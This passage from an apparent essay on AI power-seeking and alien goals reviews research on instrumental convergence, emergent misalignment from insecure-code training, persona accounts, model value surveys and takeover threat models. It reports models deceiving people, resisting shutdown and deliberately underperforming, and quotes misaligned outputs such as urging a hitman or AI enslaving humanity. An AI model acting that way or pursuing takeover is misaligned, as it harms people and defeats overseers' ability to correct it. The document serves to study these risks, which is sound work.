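Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because Gallow's Sia may care whether she is dead or idle, while Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome. Tarsney's assumption seems more realistic for an AI that wants paperclips or digits of pi, because it has no reason to care about that difference in itself.

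Tarsney also finds a limit to using power to predict an agent's choices. Suppose an agent will get one of four outcomes. It can either veto one, which makes the other three equally likely, or boost one to a probability of a half, which leaves each of the others with a sixth. If it likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth, it should use the veto to rule out the bad one. If it likes only one outcome, it should use the boost, which gives it a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent she is dealing with can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice.

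This problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for nearly any goal, unless gaining it would mean sacrificing a lot or the agent already expects to do well without it. So the thesis is most informative about a superintelligence that could realistically take over. It is much less informative about an AI in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

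Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. They can both be right, because a risk can be worth preventing even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

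### Real goals aren't random draws

The most important weakness of these results as forecasts is that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but says an AI trained for some task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have random goals, or anything close to them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

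The theorems therefore give a starting point for someone who knows nothing about a system's goals, and she should revise her expectations as she learns how developers trained it. She might expect less power-seeking than the theorems suggest if they rewarded the system for handing control back when asked, and more if they rewarded it only for finishing long projects despite every obstacle.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even an AI that seeks power might not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He notes that he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that an AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that it would care too little about the consequences to stop at some lesser amount of power. A slight flaw in its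 goals, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea, wouldn't be enough.

Thorstad doubts that language models will have flaws as serious as that. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but good answers to moral questions are only weak evidence that a model cares.

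He also points out that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe. This is some evidence for his view, but many of those cases involve very simple systems, which couldn't have taken over the world whatever their goals. His distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it is more persuasive, because it applies however capable the system is.

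### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

People who don't know a system's goal could try to infer it from the system's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and have mostly studied it as a way for machines to learn what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine an agent's goal.

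"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to guess both *p* and *R*.

Suppose a man walks past a tea shop every morning to buy coffee. The obvious explanation is that he likes coffee and is good at getting what he likes. But he could also hate coffee and always do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Let *p* be a planner that turns a reward function *R* into behaviour *p*(*R*), and let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* also gives *p*(*R*). The rational coffee lover and the anti-rational coffee hater would make the same choice in every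 situation, so no experiment on their choices could tell them apart.

Other explanations fit too. The man might want nothing at all and have a planner that sends him to the coffee shop regardless. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to give the man what he wants. Whatever the AI did, he might have a reward function by which it fell short of the best result by at least half the maximum possible amount.

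When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't rule out the coffee hater. The explanation that the man wants nothing is even simpler, because its program contains little more than a description of what he does.

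A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the program would be longer, but they don't prove it.

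Their result still allows the man to be predicted. They assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation, so she can predict him perfectly without knowing what he wants. But his goal would matter if he changed. If both men became fully rational, the coffee lover would keep buying coffee and the coffee hater would stop. Similarly, when developers make an AI better at planning, they need to know which of its earlier actions were mistakes and which were what it wanted. Developers have also seen an AI in only a small fraction of possible situations, so they need some idea of its goal to guess what it will do in the rest.

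Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as rational. A common one is that the agent is roughly rational and chooses better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the coffee hater, but it misleads when people keep making the same mistake. An observer could conclude that a man who gambles away his wages every Friday wants to be poor. Researchers can correct for this by building in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. They can also start by assuming rough rationality and let the planner adjust to fit the data.

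People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share many of the assumptions this requires. They could pass some of these on to a machine by labelling examples of behaviour with descriptions such as "he wanted the coffee" or "he picked up the wrong cup". With enough labels, the machine could learn a rough but useful concept of wanting. This is compatible with the theorem because the labels contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

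These shared assumptions are less reliable when the agent is an AI with alien goals. It is still reasonable to assume that a very capable system is roughly rational, but people's sense of what it wants could mislead them. Someone who saw a sand-counting AI carefully move a family's towels might mistake this for kindness. Developers have some evidence besides behaviour, because they know what they rewarded the system for. But several goals could have earned the same reward during training, and they might lead to very different actions afterwards.

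## How training could produce alien goals, and how human-like current models are

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anything like present training methods would give a superintelligence strange goals that nobody chose or could predict. Today's language models often seem very human, which looks like evidence against this claim, though how strong that evidence is depends on what exactly is human about them.

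### Concepts, motives and behaviour

An AI might have alien concepts, meaning that its network sorts the world into categories people don't use. It might have alien goals, or it might just behave oddly. Researchers can't observe goals directly, so they have to infer them from a model's concepts and behaviour, both of which can mislead.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared how people and language models rate sentences for grammar and for the morality of the action described. People's two ratings were almost unrelated. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave moral ratings that matched people's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), but it marked down the grammar of correct sentences about bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean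 water. Someone who tested only its moral judgement would have concluded that it thinks about goodness the way people do. Models whose developers keep the weights private didn't mix up morality and grammar, though some of them let morality affect their estimates of what things cost.

Behaviour can also be a poor guide to motives. The caring and indifferent plant managers acted alike while the fines were high, and a dinner guest who barely speaks the language may say something bizarre when he only means to thank his host.

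Carlsmith warns against calling an AI alien just because its behaviour comes from a messy mix of circuits, since human behaviour does too. He would judge it by how the whole system acts and whether it differs from a person in ways that matter. This test is sensible for situations developers can observe. For other situations, they need some idea of the model's motives, and Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would make its behaviour in new cases harder to predict.

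### Why reward doesn't settle the motive

Reinforcement learning rewards an AI's behaviour, not its motives. If two motives would lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the reward can't favour one over the other.

*IABIED Book Review*, an online summary of the book's arguments and its critics, illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to a round thing" would all have earned the full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Alignment researchers call it an inner alignment failure when an AI's goal differs from the one its developers rewarded.

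Putting the coin in random places during training helps, but only if the developers realise that its position matters, and they can't vary everything. CoinRun shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but running to the end of a level is an ordinary goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that a superintelligence's goals would be bizarre.

They argue for this with an analogy to evolution. Two aliens try to predict what humans will want once humans have evolved. One reasons that natural selection rewards passing on genes, so humans will want to pass on their genes and will eat only what nourishes them. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that usually helped with reproduction, such as a taste for sweet food. For most of history, liking sweetness and liking calories led people to the same berries, but chemists have since invented sucralose, a sweetener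 with no calories that people put in their coffee.

In the book's AI example, a chatbot called Mink learns to delight its users so that they keep paying. Its real drives happen to make it say delightful things, just as a taste for sweetness makes people eat berries. Once Mink becomes powerful and has more options, it looks for whatever satisfies those drives best, its equivalent of sucralose. That might be gibberish conversations with puppets instead of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could predict the details, because the link between what developers reward and what the AI ends up wanting is too complicated.

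The review argues that we can be confident a goal will be bad without being able to predict what it will be, just as a woman with a lottery ticket can be nearly certain she won't win without knowing which ticket will. The comparison works only if training resembles a fair draw. Critics point out that infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and almost all of them are useless for predicting new points, yet neural networks regularly learn curves that predict well because training favours some solutions over others. This doesn't show that training favours humane goals, so someone still has to find out which goals it favours.

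### Where the evolution analogy breaks down

Some critics in the review think a child's upbringing is a better comparison for training than evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas developers' algorithms adjust every connection in a network directly. The reviewer answers that much current training has two stages, rather like evolution. Developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model, much as genes build the likes and dislikes that guide a child's learning.

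Neither side's argument about the mechanics of training seems decisive. Control over every connection in a network would help a great deal if developers knew which motive they were strengthening. If they judge by behaviour alone, a precise algorithm can still strengthen the wrong motive.

A more important difference between training and natural selection, which Carlsmith points out, is that a language model already has concepts such as honesty when developers start rewarding it, so training can build motives from them. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because no human had the concept until recently. It had to work with things a brain could already detect, such as sweetness.

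But the model also has the concept of seeming honest to whoever is marking its answers. A motive based on that concept would earn at least as much reward as one based on honesty, and sometimes more. So having human concepts doesn't guarantee that a model's goals will be good. It is stronger evidence that they won't be alien, since wanting to impress an examiner is a familiar human motive.

The incidents that Carlsmith reviewed in 2025 fit this picture. Models had deceived people, resisted shutdown and deliberately underperformed on tests, but mostly to be helpful, avoid harm or finish a task, or perhaps because they had come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue for a goal that seemed especially strange. He also complains that worried researchers treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but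 don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he thinks the motives of current models may well be quite alien, and he finds some of their written reasoning creepy.

### The assistant as a character

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a more specific account of why models seem human. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a network learns in pre-training to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, because it can't predict what people write without modelling their beliefs and aims. To continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his friend, for instance, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The paper also argues that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, and that users are mostly talking to this character.

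On this view, a training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a network assigns a 99 per cent chance to the Assistant being a careful programmer and a 1 per cent chance to it being a malicious one. Suppose also that a careful programmer leaves an unannounced security hole in one task out of 1,000, and a malicious one in half of all tasks. After one example with such a hole, the chance that the Assistant is malicious should rise to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. If the user had asked for a security hole to show a class, both programmers would have supplied one, so the chance would have stayed near 1 per cent.

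These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't follow the rule exactly. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as updating on evidence. But the rule implies, surprisingly, that teaching a model one bad habit could change its whole character.

### Insecure code and film villains

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported such a change in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, their study of emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its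 answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Their control experiments fit the idea that a model draws conclusions about its own character. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, as in the classroom case. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but didn't become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. The effect also appeared in a base model with no earlier post-training, so it can't simply be a side effect of safety training.

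The misaligned answers sound human rather than alien. In one example from Betley and colleagues, a user says she has had enough of her husband, and the model suggests hiring a hitman. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AIs, it says they should enslave humanity. Both answers read like stock fiction. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misalignment. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, makes a similar point about the supposedly alien behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Some of that behaviour is antisemitic, and the essay points to Hitler as a human precedent.

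This is good evidence that misbehaving models draw on human material, but the experiment would probably have missed anything truly alien. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded those it judged incoherent, so they would have discarded any answer a retrained model gave in the kind of gibberish Mink favors.

Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it is better evidence about the model's character than about what a capable agent would pursue. Although the villainy was of a familiar kind, it surprised researchers in the field, who have since made some progress in predicting it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned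 its answer would be afterwards.

Models can also pick up human-sounding vices in ways that people don't. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy on the lists without that instruction, and it also gave misaligned answers, especially when a question's format resembled the training data. These lists contained numbers such as 666, so a person might have guessed that something was wrong with their author. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a version in which researchers removed the numbers with known bad associations, and training on a misaligned model's lists could still cause misalignment. The persona account has more trouble explaining this result, because a human reader can't learn anything about an author from a list of ordinary numbers.

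### Other evidence for the persona account

Models sometimes talk as if they had bodies. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and promised to deliver goods to a customer in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes seemed to panic while playing Pokémon, and reasoned worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to reward either behaviour, but both make sense if the network is predicting what a person in that position would say.

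In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded making paperclips, so the idea presumably came from stories and essays about dangerous AI. When a model claims to have a famous alien goal, it may therefore be repeating what was in its training text rather than reporting a goal it has.

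Researchers have also found personas inside models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) took a network's activity when it displayed a trait, such as flattery or evil, and subtracted its activity when it didn't. The difference is a pattern that researchers can add back in. When they added the "evil" pattern, the model began talking about unethical acts. Even when nobody had added it, the pattern tended to become active just before an evil answer. The experiments used two small open models. Marks and colleagues describe other work that found a direction in a network's activity that tracks how Assistant-like it is being. The direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

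These methods are much better at finding familiar traits than strange ones, because a researcher first has to describe the trait in words. Marks and colleagues add that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model acquires later. In that case, researchers would mostly find human-like patterns even if less human-like ones also had a large effect on the model's behavior.

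The account also has to explain mistakes that no person would make. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out privately that it was, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray the character. Similarly, a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too, however clever the chemist is meant to be. This explanation is plausible, but the theory would be hard to refute if every human-like act counted in its favour and every other act was blamed on the network's limitations. Marks and colleagues do say that the theory would be undermined by output that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the dialogue.

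### Is anyone behind the mask?

If the Assistant is a character, the network that plays it might have goals of its own, and Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether it does. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster that people online draw wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own unknown reasons and could one day stop. At the other end is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

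An intermediate possibility is that training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for being well informed but also for denying that it knows anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, users would be misled even though neither character lied, so a developer who checked the characters for dishonesty would find none.

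One way to look for goals behind the character is to remove the formatting that usually marks a conversation. Marks and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it a request for a poem about cats. The model treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file, much as a base model would. It didn't write a poem or pursue some project of its own, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view.

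A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks for the model. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually chose heads and tails about equally often. The Assistant's preferences affected the result even though the model was writing the user's words. The network itself may now have those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may influence everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which explanation is right, but under both, the preference against poisoning a city is one that humans share.

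### Asking models what they want

Researchers have also tried to measure models' values by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome they preferred from each of many pairs, swapping the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

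They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If both spreads are 1 and *x* scores one point higher, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The better these scores fit, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

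The fit improved with scale. Another test measured how often a model's preferences were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices were circular for less than 1 per cent. Larger models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text, in which case their preferences would come partly from human writing.

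Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers estimated how a model's score rose with the number of lives at stake, then calculated how many lives in one country it valued as much as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one nationality to another. Favoring some nationalities is a common human failing, but few people would rank them this way.

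In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as orderly as they look. Fitting scores to a fixed set of choices is fairly easy, so they tested whether the preferences carried over to altered versions of the outcomes. They rewrote outcomes as ladders with seven rungs, each better than the last. A ladder about a new medicine, for example, might run from easing a mild symptom to curing the disease. They compared every rung of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves.

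On average, only 59.5 per cent of these sequences rose or stayed level all the way up. The range was from 10.1 per cent for a base model to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, meaning that it worked through its answer before giving it. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so they were mostly contradicting themselves and not the researchers. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the largest wasn't the most consistent:

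| Model | Consistent sequences, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A sequence fails the test even if a model chooses the fourth rung ten times out of 20 and the fifth nine times. But a model that ignored the rungs and always chose the other statement would pass, and Opus 4.6, the top scorer, responded rather little to the rungs. Most sequences in the study showed a clear upward trend. Current models therefore seem to have rough preferences but not the precise ranking that the scores suggest, and the claim that scale makes them coherent looks doubtful. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which human writers also disagree.

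The ladders and the list of outcomes would both be poor at exposing an alien goal. A model that cared most about something missing from the list could still rank everything on it sensibly. Ajayi and colleagues had AI models write and check the ladders. They also dropped any outcome without an obvious better and worse direction, though an unfamiliar preference might have shown up in those outcomes.

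A third approach compares models with people directly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, 150,000 times each, and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. It scored the models and people on ten scales from social psychology, including power, tradition and benevolence. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. People were on average 0.527 units from the human mean, while the leading commercial models averaged 0.984 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.505. Most of these models were closest to a type of person who makes up about a tenth of humanity and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

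The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, which was only slightly further from the center than the average person, and a small model from the Hunyuan family, which was closer. The other models might fairly be called unrepresentative, but an extreme mixture of familiar values is different from an alien goal. The survey couldn't have detected an alien goal, such as wanting gibberish, because it only covers things that people are known to value, such as tradition.

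### Whether more reinforcement learning weakens the human imprint

If models are human-like mainly because of pre-training, they could become less so as developers do more training afterwards. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human data. Networks that started from random weights have become superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so whatever drives them to win didn't come from imitating people.

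Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might stay human-like anyway. First, later training may mostly bring out abilities that a network already has. Second, if the network can already simulate people pursuing goals, adapting that ability is easier than building a new one, much as wings and flippers evolved from the same forelimb bones. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason applies only while developers reward things that a person could plausibly do. A model that learns to run hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings would have few human characters to imitate.

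More tuning doesn't reliably make models more human-like either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that the extra training made the models' values more uniform and also shifted them. The values of Alibaba's Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, but those of early versions of Meta's Llama moved in a clearly different direction.

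Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona account getting worse at predicting what models do. They didn't measure this, though, and they think the account could become much less useful. They also point out that pre-training now includes a great deal of text about earlier chatbots, which changes the characters available to a new model. A future Assistant may resemble those chatbots as much as it resembles any human.

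## Why alien goals are feared, and how human-like a safe system must be

An AI could have very strange goals and still do no harm. If it preferred gibberish to conversation but did its work and let people switch it off, its preference would be a curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares think alien goals in a superintelligence would kill everyone. Carlsmith sets out their argument in four steps:

1. Anything like current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives.
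2. The world that such an AI most wants is one that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if developers build superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and create a world that humans would find basically worthless.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible. But even if it is true, someone still has to show that strange drives would make an AI want a worthless world and that the AI would seize the power to create one.

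### A future that lacks only novelty

The second step is a version of value fragility, an older claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values would produce a world nearly worthless by human standards. In 2009 Yudkowsky illustrated it with a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, retells the example with a superintelligence that would steer towards a future in which everyone repeats the same "best" day for ever, with good company and an excellent dinner but never a new song.

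Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this future. Engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value except novelty could probably also stop it from acting before they had finished. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude for such a near miss. The example is meant to show that even a near miss could be terrible.

Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose the value of a future is √(*p* × *n*), where *p* is the amount of pleasure in it and *n* is the amount of novelty, so neither is worth anything without the other. A planner has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and novelty but cares only about pleasure.

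| Spent on pleasure | Spent on novelty | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that aims for pleasure leaves nothing of value if it has full control. With only slight influence it does almost no damage, so its flaw might go unnoticed for years.

The result depends on novelty being essential. If the value of the future were √*p* + √*n*, the planner that spent everything on pleasure would still achieve 71 per cent of the maximum value. Yudkowsky says that only some omissions would be ruinous. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Besides a future without novelty, they include one in which people live in machines that feed them false experiences and one without consciousness.

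The result also depends on how hard the planner optimises. The general argument for value fragility is that two measures of value can agree on all the familiar options but disagree when someone searches a vastly larger range for the highest-scoring option. This requires a system that searches that widely and acts on the answer, and that nobody can stop. Carlsmith hasn't seen the argument worked out rigorously. He notes that many people expect a balance of power between several systems to help, though he doesn't know of a good explanation of why it would. He also lists values that aren't fragile in this way, such as mainly wanting to prevent suffering, or caring how things go by other people's standards as well as one's own.

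If value is this fragile, humans are a danger to one another too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with life inside an experience machine. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who points out that moral systems agree about everyday matters, such as not stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit the same cases. They diverge wildly at the extremes. One kind of utilitarian would fill the universe with pleasure, while another, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty. Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough.

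This suggests that much of the danger comes from giving any single optimiser unlimited power, whether or not its goals are alien, but it doesn't refute value fragility. For the rest of his argument, Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would produce a nearly worthless world.

### Would the AI take over?

Many different goals give an agent some reason to seek power, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. According to Carlsmith, whether an AI would attempt a takeover depends on how much it wants the power, how good its best alternative is, how averse it is to the methods a takeover would need, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

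Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences is likely to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always do slightly better with a bit more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI might instead care only about some odd version of the reward it got in training. An unlimited desire also isn't necessarily a strong one. Thorstad, for example, would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank.

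The inference from one open-ended desire to a takeover works only if the AI can take over with almost no effort or risk. That may be true of a superintelligence far ahead of everybody else. It is much less likely for systems of intermediate ability, which developers can more easily confine and watch. Carlsmith cares most about these systems, because he hopes they will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

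He is more worried that developers will give AIs long-term goals on purpose, since customers want systems that persistently pursue distant results. But a company that wants profits in five years has no commercial reason to build an AI with goals for the state of the galaxy in a billion years. Some useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, hardly need long-term goals.

The standard argument implies that even an AI with perfect values would have a reason to take over, because it could do more good in charge than by taking orders from people who make mistakes. Whether an AI's goals are alien mostly affects what happens after a takeover.

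### Would a little care be enough?

Even an AI with mostly alien goals might care about people slightly, but Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, first considers one that doesn't care at all. It would have no reason to leave the sun alone, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It could also burn living things for fuel. It would have a motive to get rid of people even if it didn't need their atoms, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build a second, which could be a serious rival. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around.

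In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares hadn't considered the quantities involved. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources as a result. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. If sparing people takes so little, even a tiny preference for their survival could be enough for an AI to spare them, and Christiano doesn't see how anyone can be confident that an AI would lack one.

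He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around half. AIs at war with one another might not be able to risk even a few days' delay, and a weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Or an AI might prefer something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

*If Anyone Builds It* lists ways that things could go wrong even if an AI cared slightly about people. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish within a small budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people permanently to the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve humanity only after editing it, much as kind-hearted conservationists might remove agonising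 parasites from nature if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think an AI would have to care about people in just the right way for things to go well, and that a small amount of the right kind of care is nearly as hard to produce as a large amount.

Their list is good evidence that "caring a little" is too vague to be reassuring. But it can't show how likely each kind of care is, and in several of the examples people survive, though not in a way they would choose. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a disaster. Most people would consider it important whether humanity ends up dead or in something like an alien zoo, but Soares says he hasn't thought much about this because he is mostly concerned with making the future of the whole universe wonderful.

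*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as low-effort and very speculative, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. It also counts changing someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent as death.

The extinction figure has three parts. There is a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, for example by boiling the oceans, a 4 per cent chance that everyone dies because an AI actively wants people dead or drastically altered, and about a 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, so the expected death toll across all cases is roughly half of all people.

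The estimated chance that industrial expansion would kill most people would be much higher if AIs had no motive for sparing them. The author gave an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive and a 20 per cent chance that a small one wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive would spare people. More of this optimism comes from trade than from kindness, since aliens or other powerful beings might compensate an AI for keeping people alive. In a later comment, the author gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own reasons to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on them. The author also raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 per cent.

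One commenter also questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one per cent of her basket with apples. Likewise, an AI might mildly prefer a world with people in it and still choose an extra galaxy, since even a billionth of its resources could include one. The author answered that some care doesn't work this way, since few people would wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy, however much they could do with it.

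Whether people survive depends on the form of an AI's preferences as well as their strength. An AI that sets aside something for people however rich it becomes would spare them, but one that puts every piece of matter to the use it values most probably wouldn't. Nobody knows which form training would produce, so it would be foolish to risk eight billion lives by assuming it will be one or the other.

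### Corrigible and sovereign systems

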